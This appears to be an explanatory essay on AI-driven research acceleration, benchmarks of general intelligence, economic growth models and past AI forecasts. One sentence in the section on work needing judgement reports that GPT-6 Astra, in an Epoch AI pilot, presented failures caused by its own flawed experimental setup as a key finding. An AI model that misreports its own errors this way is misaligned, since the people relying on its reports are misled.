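Lorica reports that METR looked for bottlenecks inside Anthropic and found nothing obvious that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz adds that METR saw no strong diminishing returns, but that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks. This is the best evidence available from people who have seen the company's data, but a one-year outlook can't rule out a bottleneck that appears only after AI has multiplied research labour much further.

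Forecasters in a small pilot survey thought a rapid acceleration was unlikely. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (METR, August 2025) surveyed eight experts and ten "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting events. They estimated the probability that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024, a threefold acceleration. The experts' median estimate was 20%, and the superforecasters' was 8%.

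If AI proved better than human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month, the experts' median probability of progress tripling would barely change, to 20.5%, while the superforecasters' would rise to 18%. Even then, most of them would not have expected progress to triple. The survey was too small for much confidence in the exact numbers, and the respondents had not seen the speed-up at Anthropic, which is smaller than threefold but came within about a year of the survey.

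A runaway could also be narrow. The loop only needs AI to become better at improving algorithms, which it can practise on problems with measurable results. Cunningham and colleagues think this kind of acceleration is more likely in the near term than acceleration across all abilities. It could eventually spread to other abilities if the narrow system discovered, for example, how to make models learn from far fewer examples.

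## Does recent progress lead towards general intelligence?

AI's biggest gains so far have been in mathematics and programming. Whether this progress leads to human-level AI depends on how far it extends to other fields.

### Proofs, physics problems and exam questions

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns where a particular function equals zero, which helps mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how volunteers confirmed within a day that the proof is correct. They checked that the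 code proves the hypothesis itself and not a similar but easier statement. They also ran several independent checking programs, two of which have themselves been proved unable to accept a false argument.

AI reached this level very quickly. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that mathematicians tried Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve on 67 problems in 2025. It made small improvements on the best known solutions to 23 of them, matched the best on 36 and fell short on the other eight. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes how an unreleased version of Claude tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis in August 2026, though it improved a long-standing result about the share of zeros that must obey the hypothesis. The proof came three months after Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve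 math’s hardest problem* said the problem was "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago".

Claude might not have found the result alone. *No. 035* (Torres, 2026) cites a report that contrasts Alpöge's months of expert guidance with the hundreds of results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. But *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The October results are less important individually, but they are better evidence of what a model can do by itself.

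The argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years, according to a number theorist whom Torres cites. That range is much broader than AlphaGo's skill, but it is still one branch of one subject. Mathematicians also have to explain their work, and the result was far less impressive in this respect, since written versions of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages. De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof should give people insight, which this one does not. Their objection concerns the purpose of mathematics and does not diminish the ability needed to find the argument. But it does identify a gap, because a person who had found the proof could probably have told a colleague the main idea.

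A month earlier, AI had overturned the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a basic assumption of computer science. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether *n* true-or-false variables can be set to meet every condition in a list, where each condition involves three of the variables. Trying every combination can take 2^*n* steps. Better methods exist, but the hypothesis implied that the work would always grow exponentially. For example, a method that takes 2^(*n*/10) steps doubles its work with every ten extra variables. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI found a method that takes fewer steps than any such exponential method once *n* is large enough. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Fortnow, 2026) notes that it came with a proof checked in Lean. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core of the company's own refutation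 with no human input.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis confirmed what mathematicians had long expected. The other result contradicted expert opinion by disproving a hypothesis that many theorems in computer science relied on, so a system that could only repeat expert opinion would not have found it.

AI has shown similar ability in physics. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research calculations, so it could not have memorised the answers. It got 49 right at an average cost of under $3 each, on problems that would typically take a world expert up to a day. Several of its answers looked wrong at first only because the human solutions contained errors. However, a physicist had already turned each problem into a well-defined calculation, which can be the harder part of research.

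Humanity's Last Exam has expert-written questions on far more subjects, from chemistry to classics. Phan and colleagues (2025) introduced it and found that the best model scored 8%. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable could use tools and the earlier models could not, so the increase somewhat overstates how much more models know, but it is still very large. However, every question has a short answer that its author already knew, and few jobs consist of such questions.

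Models have also become better at using ordinary software. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and took about 40 minutes per task. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes.

### Work that needs judgement

Observers disagree about how much the mathematical results show about general intelligence. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, quotes Yudkowsky's view that the Riemann hypothesis was the "obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI", but also considers a world in which models can prove the hardest theorems but struggle to plan a wedding. Tests based on real jobs help to distinguish between these possibilities.

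Epoch AI has tried to automate its own work. Its *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) compares relying on benchmarks to searching under a streetlight. Epoch researcher Anson Ho instead gave AI some of his own tasks in February 2026, and it failed them all. In October the group tried again with a larger set of regular staff tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research, and marked the results as it would mark an employee's. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models met 65% of the requirements on average.

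The mistakes were often errors of judgement. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing too little text to work with, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart even though it had received many examples of Epoch AI's style.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested newer models in November. Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although their ECI scores are almost the same. None of the six models met the staff standard on any task. They tended to reuse existing ideas and rely on their first attempt, and they preferred their own work to better work by people.

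"None on any task" makes models seem less capable than they are, because Epoch AI removes a task once models can do it. It had already dropped basic chart-making, which it now partly automates. Any test maintained this way will mostly contain tasks that models fail.

The Remote Labor Index is a better measure of change. It has 240 freelance projects, such as game development and architecture, that professionals completed for pay. The average project took 28.9 hours and cost $632.60, according to UNU's *Beyond the Hype*. An agent succeeds if judges think a reasonable client would accept its work. *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds* (Jones, 2025) reports that the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. The early successes were mostly small jobs, such as logos and sound effects for retro games. HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as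 you think, research finds* put the best score at still under 5% in mid-2026 and said it had "barely moved". By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%.

A client would still reject nearly six in ten of its projects. But the increase is the best evidence that progress is spreading, because no program can decide whether a client would accept an architect's drawings. Progress has spread unevenly, however. GPT-6 Astra scored only about 21%, even though Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives it an ECI score of 166, two points above Fable 5.1, so high scores on ordinary benchmarks do not guarantee that a model can finish a paid project.

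The same gap appears within programming. In METR's March 2026 study of code written by AI agents, maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed automatic tests. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) gives poor code quality and broken conventions as the reasons. A test can confirm that a program produces the right output, but not that other programmers will understand it. The agents dated from 2024 and 2025, so the study is better evidence about automatic tests than about the agents of late 2026.

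Models are even worse at judging research. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to pick the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. When Wang (2026) repeated the test in November, two newer models scored near chance and a third scored below it. With only 92 pairs, guessing could easily produce a score anywhere from 40% to 60%, so the apparent decline since August may be luck, but all of these scores are clearly below the human estimate of 77%.

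AI models show some signs of improving judgement. According to Newsroom America, the AI tests that models designed for METR a year ago were "clearly below the bar", while those designed by newer models such as Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar".

### Why are the gains largest where computers can check the answers?

Reinforcement learning works best when rewards are accurate and easy to produce. Suppose a model solves a hard equation once in a thousand attempts. If a program can check the answers, a developer can run many thousands of attempts and reward the few that worked. This is much harder for tasks where only an expert can recognise a good answer, because an expert has to judge every attempt.

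Unreliable judges make this harder. Suppose a judge picks the better of two research proposals 60% of the time. A majority vote would need about 65 such judges, deciding independently, to be right 95% of the time. Asking one AI model 65 times would help much less, because the same blind spots would affect every vote.

Checking also helps after training. A model working on a proof can try an idea and, if Lean rejects it, try another. A badly planned experiment gives no such warning, so GPT-6 Astra could mistake its own error for a discovery.

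Some of the shortfall may come from missing information. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* asks why AI does not take over even short tasks such as answering emails. The AI often does not know whether the user wants a job on offer, when they are free or what they said in an earlier conversation. A brilliant new employee would have the same trouble. Access to calendars, files and past conversations would solve part of the problem without any increase in intelligence. It would not have fixed Fable 5.1's cluttered chart, since the model already had plenty of examples to follow.

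The gap between AI's performance on tests and in real work is large. Naam finds that, at an 80% success rate, benchmark scores imply AI can complete tasks 33 times as long as it can in OpenAI's own work and 41 times as long as it can in Google's, and that the gap is growing.

### Could scaling current methods be enough?

Supporters of scaling expect these weaknesses to shrink as companies use more compute, data and reinforcement learning. *GPT 4.5*, notes on a discussion with the OpenAI team behind that model, quotes the claim that "lower test loss means greater intelligence". Developers can predict the loss because it falls smoothly as training runs grow. A model that predicts text well enough has to capture some of whatever produced the text, including its writers' judgement.

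The history of language models gives this view some support. The models used to fail at arithmetic, long programs and unfamiliar puzzles, and they improved at all of these without anyone building in a separate faculty for each. The recent jump in scores on the Remote Labor Index came from work that is much harder to grade automatically.

Loss is only loosely connected to any particular ability. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses but very different abilities. Nobody knows what loss a model would need to do original research in neuroscience, or how to find out before building the model.

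The meaning of "current methods" also keeps changing. In 2022 the phrase meant pretraining followed by some training on human feedback, and it now includes large-scale reinforcement learning, long reasoning and tool use. If every future addition counts as scaling, the claim can never be wrong. A more testable version is that doing more of what developers already do will be enough. This would look much less likely if scores on TASTE stayed near chance for several more generations of models, and much more likely if they rose as quickly as scores on the Remote Labor Index.

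### What might be missing?

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, wrote *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), an essay that supporters of scaling often cite. It argues that general methods that take advantage of growing compute have repeatedly beaten methods that build in human knowledge. Yet in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton argued that language models were a dead end. He said they learn what a person would say, whereas an animal learns by acting, seeing what happens and adjusting. He added that the models stop learning when their training ends.

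Reinforcement learning partly answers the complaint about imitation, since models now train on what happens when they run code or use a website. But they still do not learn on the job. An employee will usually remember a serious mistake a month later, but a model's parameters do not change as it works, so it has only its notes and whatever else fits in its input. Epoch AI tests this with EBR-bench, in which models repeatedly play a complex board game, Earthborne Rangers. *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) reported "little evidence of AI learning from experience". Developers can train each new model on what the last one did, but that takes months, and many customers would not want to share what their agents had learned.

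Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks AI needs a model of the physical world. He estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and that the eyes send the brain about 2 million bytes a second, for a total of roughly 10^14 bytes. A large model is trained on about the same amount of text, which would take a person hundreds of thousands of years to read. But the child sees cups fall and break, while a model that learns from text gets only descriptions. LeCun wants systems that learn from video how to predict the results of their actions and use those predictions to plan.

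Bytes are a poor measure of how much a child learns, because most of the data the eyes send barely changes from one moment to the next. People blind from birth can also reason as well as anyone else without that data. LeCun's argument is therefore stronger for robots than for intellectual work, though some intellectual work, such as engineering, depends on knowing how objects behave.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, is more concerned about how much practice models need. In a November 2025 interview with Patel, he compared a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best in the world with another who practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career. Sutskever thinks models are like the first student but with far more practice, so they will handle unfamiliar work less well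 than their test results suggest.

A child may hear about 100 million words by their early teens, while a large model trains on tens of trillions of word fragments. This inefficiency need not prevent human-level AI, because a company can train a model once and then run millions of copies of it. It matters most where little data exists, such as in a new field of science or on a problem that only one firm has. A machine meant to go beyond what people know would often have little data to learn from.

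### Is "general intelligence" too vague to measure?

Chollet, who rejects the intelligence explosion partly because he thinks all intelligence is specialised, has proposed a way to measure it nonetheless. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argues that skill at a task is not intelligence, because developers can buy skill with enough training. He measures how efficiently a system acquires new skills. In simplified form, the measure is the average over many tasks of

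(difficulty of generalising) / (built-in knowledge + experience)

Suppose two people reach the same standard at an unfamiliar card game, one after five games and the other after fifty. If they started with the same knowledge, the first is more intelligent by this measure.

Chollet's ARC tests use problems that require little prior knowledge. In the original version, a few pairs of coloured grids illustrate a rule, and the solver has to apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3 uses small games without instructions, so players have to discover both the rules and the goal. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every game and the leading AI models scored below 1%. OpenAI reports a score of 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra.

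Astra had some help from an adapter that preserved its reasoning between steps, which the older models on OpenAI's chart did not have, according to the software company MindStudio. But real products often work this way. MindStudio also reports that the ARC Prize team called the result a genuine step change in interactive reasoning but not proof of general intelligence. Even by Chollet's own measure, the score alone cannot show whether Astra has general intelligence, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how much it practised on similar games.

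Hendrycks and colleagues' test of ten mental abilities raises a different problem of how to combine the scores. GPT-5 scored 57% as a simple average, but a reader's comment on Hong and colleagues' article mentions a version that penalises uneven profiles and lowers the score to about 24%. The right penalty depends on whether strengths can make up for weaknesses. If a system scores 100% in one area and 0% in another, the ordinary average is 50%, while the geometric mean (the square root of their product) is zero. The ordinary average suits a system that can work around its weakness, perhaps by keeping notes instead of forming memories, while the geometric mean suits one that cannot do the job without the missing ability.

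Some people think general intelligence has already arrived. According to Latent Space, Greg Brockman said so when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, reports that the business professor Ethan Mollick calls Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI". Yet that model did not meet Epoch AI's standard on any task. Mollick and Epoch AI may well agree about what Fable 5.2 can do and differ only on how many weaknesses a general intelligence may have. Because the term "AGI" is vague, it is hard to say when AGI has arrived, but people can still measure how many freelance projects a machine can complete.

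### How have the sceptics' predictions fared?

Predictions that language models would never be able to do a particular task have often been wrong. In a January 2022 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, LeCun said that no text explains that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, so even a "GPT-5000" would not learn it. Chatbots were answering such questions correctly within about a year.

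LeCun also argued that errors would build up in long answers. If a model has a probability *e* of making an error at each word fragment, the probability that it produces *n* fragments without an error is (1 − *e*)^*n*. When *e* is 0.1%, that is 37% for 1,000 fragments and less than 0.01% for 10,000. The arithmetic is correct, but the argument assumes that a model cannot recover from a mistake. Reasoning models can correct their own mistakes, and outside checks catch many of the errors they miss. Claude helped to produce a valid proof of 17 million lines, which would have been very unlikely without such corrections.

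Doubts about AI's mathematics became outdated even faster. Before the Riemann proof, Gebru and Bender (2026) argued in *「超知能」近づく？* that AI's mathematical results were less novel than they looked. That claim is much harder to defend now. Even people who took the technology seriously expected slower progress. According to Williams, the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. The hypothesis is one of seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million, and OpenAI had already announced a solution to another in September (Scientific American, *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*). Superforecasters still gave only a 10% chance that anyone would solve one more by the end of 2026.

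Criticisms of how models learn have held up better. Sutton's complaint that models do not learn on the job still largely applies, and the results from real work support Sutskever's view that test scores overstate their abilities. His best-known prediction has a mixed record. In a December 2024 talk, he said that pretraining "as we know it" would end, because there is only one internet and developers were running out of new text. Much of the progress over the following year came from reinforcement learning. But in 2026, OpenAI's pretraining losses began to fall several times faster than before.

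## Would superhuman AI change the rest of the world as fast?

Superhuman AI would cause a break in history only if its work changed life well beyond mathematics and software. Many economists expect this wider change to be slow, because an economy depends on many different tasks and AI is unlikely to speed them all up at once.

### Weak links

The bottlenecks that can slow AI research also affect ordinary work. Suppose a building permit requires ten tasks, one after another, and each takes ten days. AI learns to do nine of them instantly, but an inspector still has to monitor the ground at the site for ten days. The permit now takes ten days instead of 100, which is only ten times as fast, and improving the AI at those nine tasks would not shorten this further. If the inspection had taken up half of the original time, the process would be only twice as fast.

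Economists call tasks that hold back the rest "weak links". Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, use the idea to estimate how much AI could add to the economy. Their model depends on the elasticity of substitution, *σ*, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When *σ* is below 1, every task is essential, and an unlimited amount of some tasks still produces only a limited total. Suppose machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share *s* of GDP, while the amount of other work stays the same. Output then rises by a factor of

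(1/(1 − *s*))^(*σ*/(1 − *σ*))

Software is about 2% of American GDP. Jones and Tonetti assume that cognitive work, the kind a remote worker could do on a computer, is about a third.

| *σ* | Gain in GDP from infinitely productive software | Gain from infinitely productive cognitive work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |

Their main results use 0.3. At 1 or above, the gain would be infinite, so a great deal depends on this one number.

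The figures for cognitive work are probably too low, because the calculation assumes the replaced workers stay idle. If they all moved to the remaining tasks and did them as well as the people already there, output at a *σ* of 0.3 would rise by nearly 80% rather than 19%. The calculation also assumes a fixed list of tasks that machines can do, but AI that designed capable robots would soon add to that list, and each addition would remove a weak link.

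### When would automation make growth explode?

As long as some tasks need people, an economy that keeps building machines will eventually run short of workers. If machines can do every task, including building more machines, that limit disappears. Output *Y* is then proportional to the stock of machines and other capital *K*:

*Y* = *BK*

where *B* is the output from each unit of capital. Suppose the economy invests a fifth of its output and 5% of its capital wears out each year, the values that Jones and Tonetti use. Capital and output both grow at a yearly rate of 0.2*B* − 0.05. If *B* is 0.4, that is 3%. If *B* doubles to 0.8, growth rises to 11%, and if it doubles again, to 27%.

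Full automation of production would therefore bring steady growth, perhaps very fast, but growth would keep accelerating only if new ideas kept raising *B*. In 2019, the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones published a model that covers both production and the creation of ideas. As Jones and Tonetti summarise it, explosive growth is possible if AI fully automates both, but bottlenecks may prevent it. More ideas would raise output, which would pay for more machines to do research. As with AI research, diminishing returns could stop this loop from accelerating.

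Jones and Tonetti extend the model so that new ideas determine which tasks machines take over. They consider what would happen if machines could never do 5% of tasks, perhaps including sitting up with a confused dementia patient or running a kindergarten class. Automating the other 95% would make output about 3.6 times as high. Growth would then slow to the rate at which people get better at the tasks that remain. If machines could eventually do every task, growth would explode.

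In simulations, if machines keep improving at the pace typical of American business since 1950, growth in income per person rises only from 2% to 2.5% a year by 2075. Whether machines will ever be able to do the last few tasks makes almost no difference over that period. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

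These dates are uncertain. Nobody had recorded which tasks machines took over in each decade, so Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT, a step they call "heroic". If automation was half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, their minimum estimate of how much faster machines have improved than people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

Both simulations also base their pace of automation on the past. In *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor responds to a version whose fastest scenario reached 13% growth by 2040. He expects at least 30% by then because he thinks automation will come sooner. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, thinks the two camps disagree largely because economists treat weak links as a serious constraint. Someone who expects superhuman AI soon could accept the theory of weak links and still expect explosive growth,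 as long as AI removed the links quickly.

### Are there signs of an economic singularity?

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus looks for early signs of explosive growth in American data. He uses "singularity" to mean the point at which economic growth passes 20% a year, a narrower meaning than a break in history. He argues that cheaper computing leads there only if information can easily replace other things, either in what people buy or in how firms produce it. He notes, for example, that people cannot eat what their phones produce.

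Five of his seven tests were negative. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* has since updated some of them and added others. In July 2026 it rated six of its 12 indicators as neutral, four as mild evidence of a transformation and two as strong evidence. It reported "no decisive evidence of transformation at present".

| Nordhaus's test | His result in 2015 | More recent evidence |
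|---|---|---|
| Do fast-improving industries take a growing share of spending? | No | Not among Stanford's indicators |
| Is productivity growth rising? | No | Neutral |
| Is capital's share of income rising? | Yes | Strong evidence |
| Are capital goods getting cheaper at a faster rate? | No | Not among Stanford's indicators |
| Is capital growing much faster than output? | No | Dropped by Stanford as ambiguous |
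| Is information capital a growing share of all capital? | Yes | Mild to strong evidence, depending on the measure |
| Are wages rising faster? | No | Real hourly pay up only 0.7% in the year to the third quarter of 2026 |

The pay figure comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026).

The two strong indicators are capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business capital. Both have been rising since long before today's AI. Stanford's method compares each indicator with its level in 2010, so a slow rise that continues can eventually count as strong evidence.

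In Nordhaus's simulation, growth passes 20% at about the time capital's share of income passes 80%. Labour's share of American business output fell to 52.7% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. That leaves 47.3% for capital and other costs. If this rises by 0.42 percentage points a year, the rate Nordhaus found for capital's share in the same sector after 2000, it will reach 80% in about 2104, close to the date of around 2100 that he estimated a decade ago.

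However, a projection at a constant rate assumes that there will be no acceleration, which is the point in dispute. The tests can also detect a transformation only after AI has begun to change the economy. In one test, a sign of transformation may even count as evidence against it. Nordhaus expected capital to grow faster than output, but the Stanford team expects each unit of capital to produce more and more, so that capital would eventually shrink relative to output. A commenter on *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a forum discussion of the paper, also objects that the tests rely on a fairly short run of data. The results are good evidence that explosive growth had not begun by mid-2026, but weak evidence about the next 20 years.

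### Does AI spread at the speed of institutions?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue that AI is a "normal technology". They expect it to have large effects, but "on the timescale of decades" (quoted in Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*). According to their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, benefits and risks come from using AI, not from developing it, and a long chain of causes separates a more capable model from its effects on society.

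*AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides by Narayanan, divides the path from invention to widespread change into four stages. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies turn it into a product, such as a code editor with AI built in. Early users try the product, perhaps to make simple apps for themselves. Finally, people change how they work and live to take advantage of it. A breakthrough can speed up the first stage without affecting the last.

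Factory electrification is a standard example of slow adaptation. Owners who replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor gained fairly little. The big gains came decades later, after owners redesigned whole factories around many small motors. A hospital that adopts AI may likewise have to change its records, staff duties and rules about who is responsible for mistakes.

One reply is that AI, unlike an electric motor, could do much of this work itself. It could connect old computer systems, rewrite procedures and train staff. A capable enough agent could use the same email, files and software as a new employee, so an office could start using it without a redesign. New companies could organize around AI and take customers from firms that were slow to adapt.

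This reply is strong for work that consists mostly of information. Installing business software takes months largely because skilled people are scarce, and AI could end that scarcity. The reply is weaker where the delay comes from permission, trust or physical construction. An AI could write a perfect application for a power line in a minute, but landowners could still object and someone would have to put up the pylons. Governments and voters can also choose to slow things down. JS Denain and Anson Ho of Epoch AI make a related criticism of predictions that automated research will soon lead to nanotechnology or near-light-speed spacecraft. They say these predictions often rest on AI's growing ability alone, without serious analysis of how hard such things are to build.

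Workplaces were fairly slow to adopt generative AI at first. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* reports that the share of work hours involving generative AI rose from 4.1% in late 2024 to 5.7% by mid-2025. Even if AI had doubled what people produced in those hours, total output would have been only about 5.7% higher. But most people were using it for separate tasks, such as writing or looking things up, so these figures are weak evidence of how quickly firms would adopt an agent that could do a whole job.

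### Productivity and discoveries so far

American output per hour has grown at an ordinary pace. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* gave the first estimate of growth for the year to the third quarter of 2026, which the bureau later revised to 2.4%. Growth since late 2019 has averaged 2.3% a year, faster than the 1.5% of the previous business cycle but about the same as the 2.2% average since 1947. It is well below the 4.2% at which Jones and Tonetti's computer-industry scenario starts. Output per hour takes about 29 years to double at 2.4% a year, and would take less than four at Nordhaus's 20%.

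In the third quarter alone, productivity grew much faster, at an annual rate of 4.9%, the highest in six years. But quarterly figures are erratic, and the first estimate for this one was 3.6%. Several more quarters like it would be harder to dismiss.

Discoveries might speed up before the economy does. METR's *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?* (2026), by Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush, uses public records from many fields to check whether progress sped up around the start of 2026. AI agents gathered and analysed the data, and METR warns that some mistakes probably remain. By August, the discovery of software flaws had accelerated sharply and progress in mathematics had probably accelerated somewhat, but algorithm optimisation showed no clear change.

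In mathematics, AI had helped solve three problems from well-known lists of open questions, one of them only partly. METR considered this weak evidence, but the study came before AI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which make the case for an acceleration much stronger. The number of papers is a poorer guide. Monthly submissions in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging things, rose from 377 in January to 743 in July. But Brand (2026) found in *Where is the acceleration of science?* that papers did not seem to contain more results, and that the field with the fastest growth in papers was AI.

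The lack of change in optimisation is more surprising, because computers can easily check the results. METR examined seven records, including the speed of commercial planning software and the strength of the chess program Stockfish. Stockfish has gained about 50 rating points a year on fixed hardware since 2013, with no sign of a recent speed-up. METR suggests that people may have spent less on using AI for such problems, or that AI may be less good at them. AI companies may also be keeping their best algorithms secret, in which case the public record would leave out much of the progress inside companies such as Anthropic.

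### Software flaws and a new drug

The surge in disclosed software flaws is the clearest sign so far of AI speeding up a whole field. OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, disclosed six security flaws in all of 2025 and 39 by early August 2026. Microsoft's total rose from 1,243 in 2025 to 1,927 by August 11, 2026, about 2.5 times the 2025 rate. Epoch AI counted around 1,500 serious flaws disclosed by 21 notable organisations in June. That was more than 3.5 times the monthly record before the release of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic said could find such flaws by itself.

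AI's exact share of the additional discoveries is unclear. METR confirmed that AI had found 18 of OpenSSL's 39 flaws, but AI is mentioned in connection with only 26 of Microsoft's. Companies may also have searched harder by every method because they feared attackers equipped with AI. Many of the additional flaws are minor. In cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data, 12 of the 15 flaws credited to AI were of low severity, compared with 10 of the other 21.

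Known harm from security flaws has grown much more slowly than the number of flaws disclosed. In the first half of 2026, the security company VulnCheck recorded 45% more disclosed flaws than in the previous six months, but only 10% more that attackers were known to have used. Defenders may be fixing flaws before attackers can use them, but it is too early to be sure because attacks often come months or years after disclosure.

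Charles Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links slow AI's benefits but may speed up its risks. A working bank depends on thousands of tasks going right, so an attacker may need to sabotage only one. Superhuman hacking could therefore cause a historic disruption while GDP is still growing at an ordinary rate.

Medicine is one of the slower cases. The drug company Insilico Medicine announced in *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3* (September 2026) that it had begun a Phase 3 trial of rentosertib, a treatment for lung scarring that it found with AI. Phase 3 is normally the last and largest stage of testing before approval. In the same announcement, Insilico calls this the first Phase 3 trial of a drug from generative AI, and the trial's lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if all goes well. Better AI cannot shorten that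 wait much, because doctors have to see what happens to patients' lungs over time.

AI could still help by choosing better drugs to test. Suppose one drug in ten now succeeds in trials, and better choices raise that to two in ten. The same number of trials would then produce twice as many new medicines, though each would still take just as long to reach patients.

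## When is human-level or superhuman AI expected, and how have past forecasts fared?

Early forecasters tended to expect human-level AI far too soon. Since 2025, most forecasters have underestimated how fast AI would improve.

### Predictions from 1957 to 2005

In 1957, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new theorem. Deep Blue beat Kasparov 40 years later. In 1996, a program proved the Robbins conjecture, an open problem in algebra, but the result was minor compared with those of 2026. In 1965, Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. He was wrong by decades, since the best-known AI programs of 1985 were expert systems, which applied hand-written rules in one narrow field.

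In the same year as Simon's forecast, Good wrote in a passage Vinge quotes that it was "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. A forecast at slightly better than even odds can fail even when the reasoning is sound, but no machine was close in 2000. Like Vinge, Good assumed that designers would first need to understand more about the human brain or human thought. Machine learning has made that understanding less necessary.

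Vinge knew about this record when he wrote in 1993. Charles Platt, a fellow writer, had pointed out that for three decades AI enthusiasts had been promising success within thirty years. Vinge therefore gave fixed dates, saying he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He based this forecast on the steady improvement of computer hardware. Most participants at a 1992 workshop had thought computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years, and Vinge expected the software to take longer.

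The first half of Vinge's forecast was right, and the deadline for the second half is four years away. He also wrote that if he was wrong, hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s because people could not automate the design work, and nothing would ever "wake up". Computing power has instead kept growing quickly.

Kurzweil has predicted human-level AI by 2029 since his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he put the singularity in 2045, when he expects the machine intelligence created each year to be a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence was in 2005. Many AI researchers long considered 2029 much too early. It now falls between the most aggressive and the more cautious current forecasts, though this doesn't show that it is correct.

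### Recent forecasts have mostly been too slow

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts by several groups with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic, since what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

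The largest errors were in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 published AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came in 2026, 28 years earlier. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He had also predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

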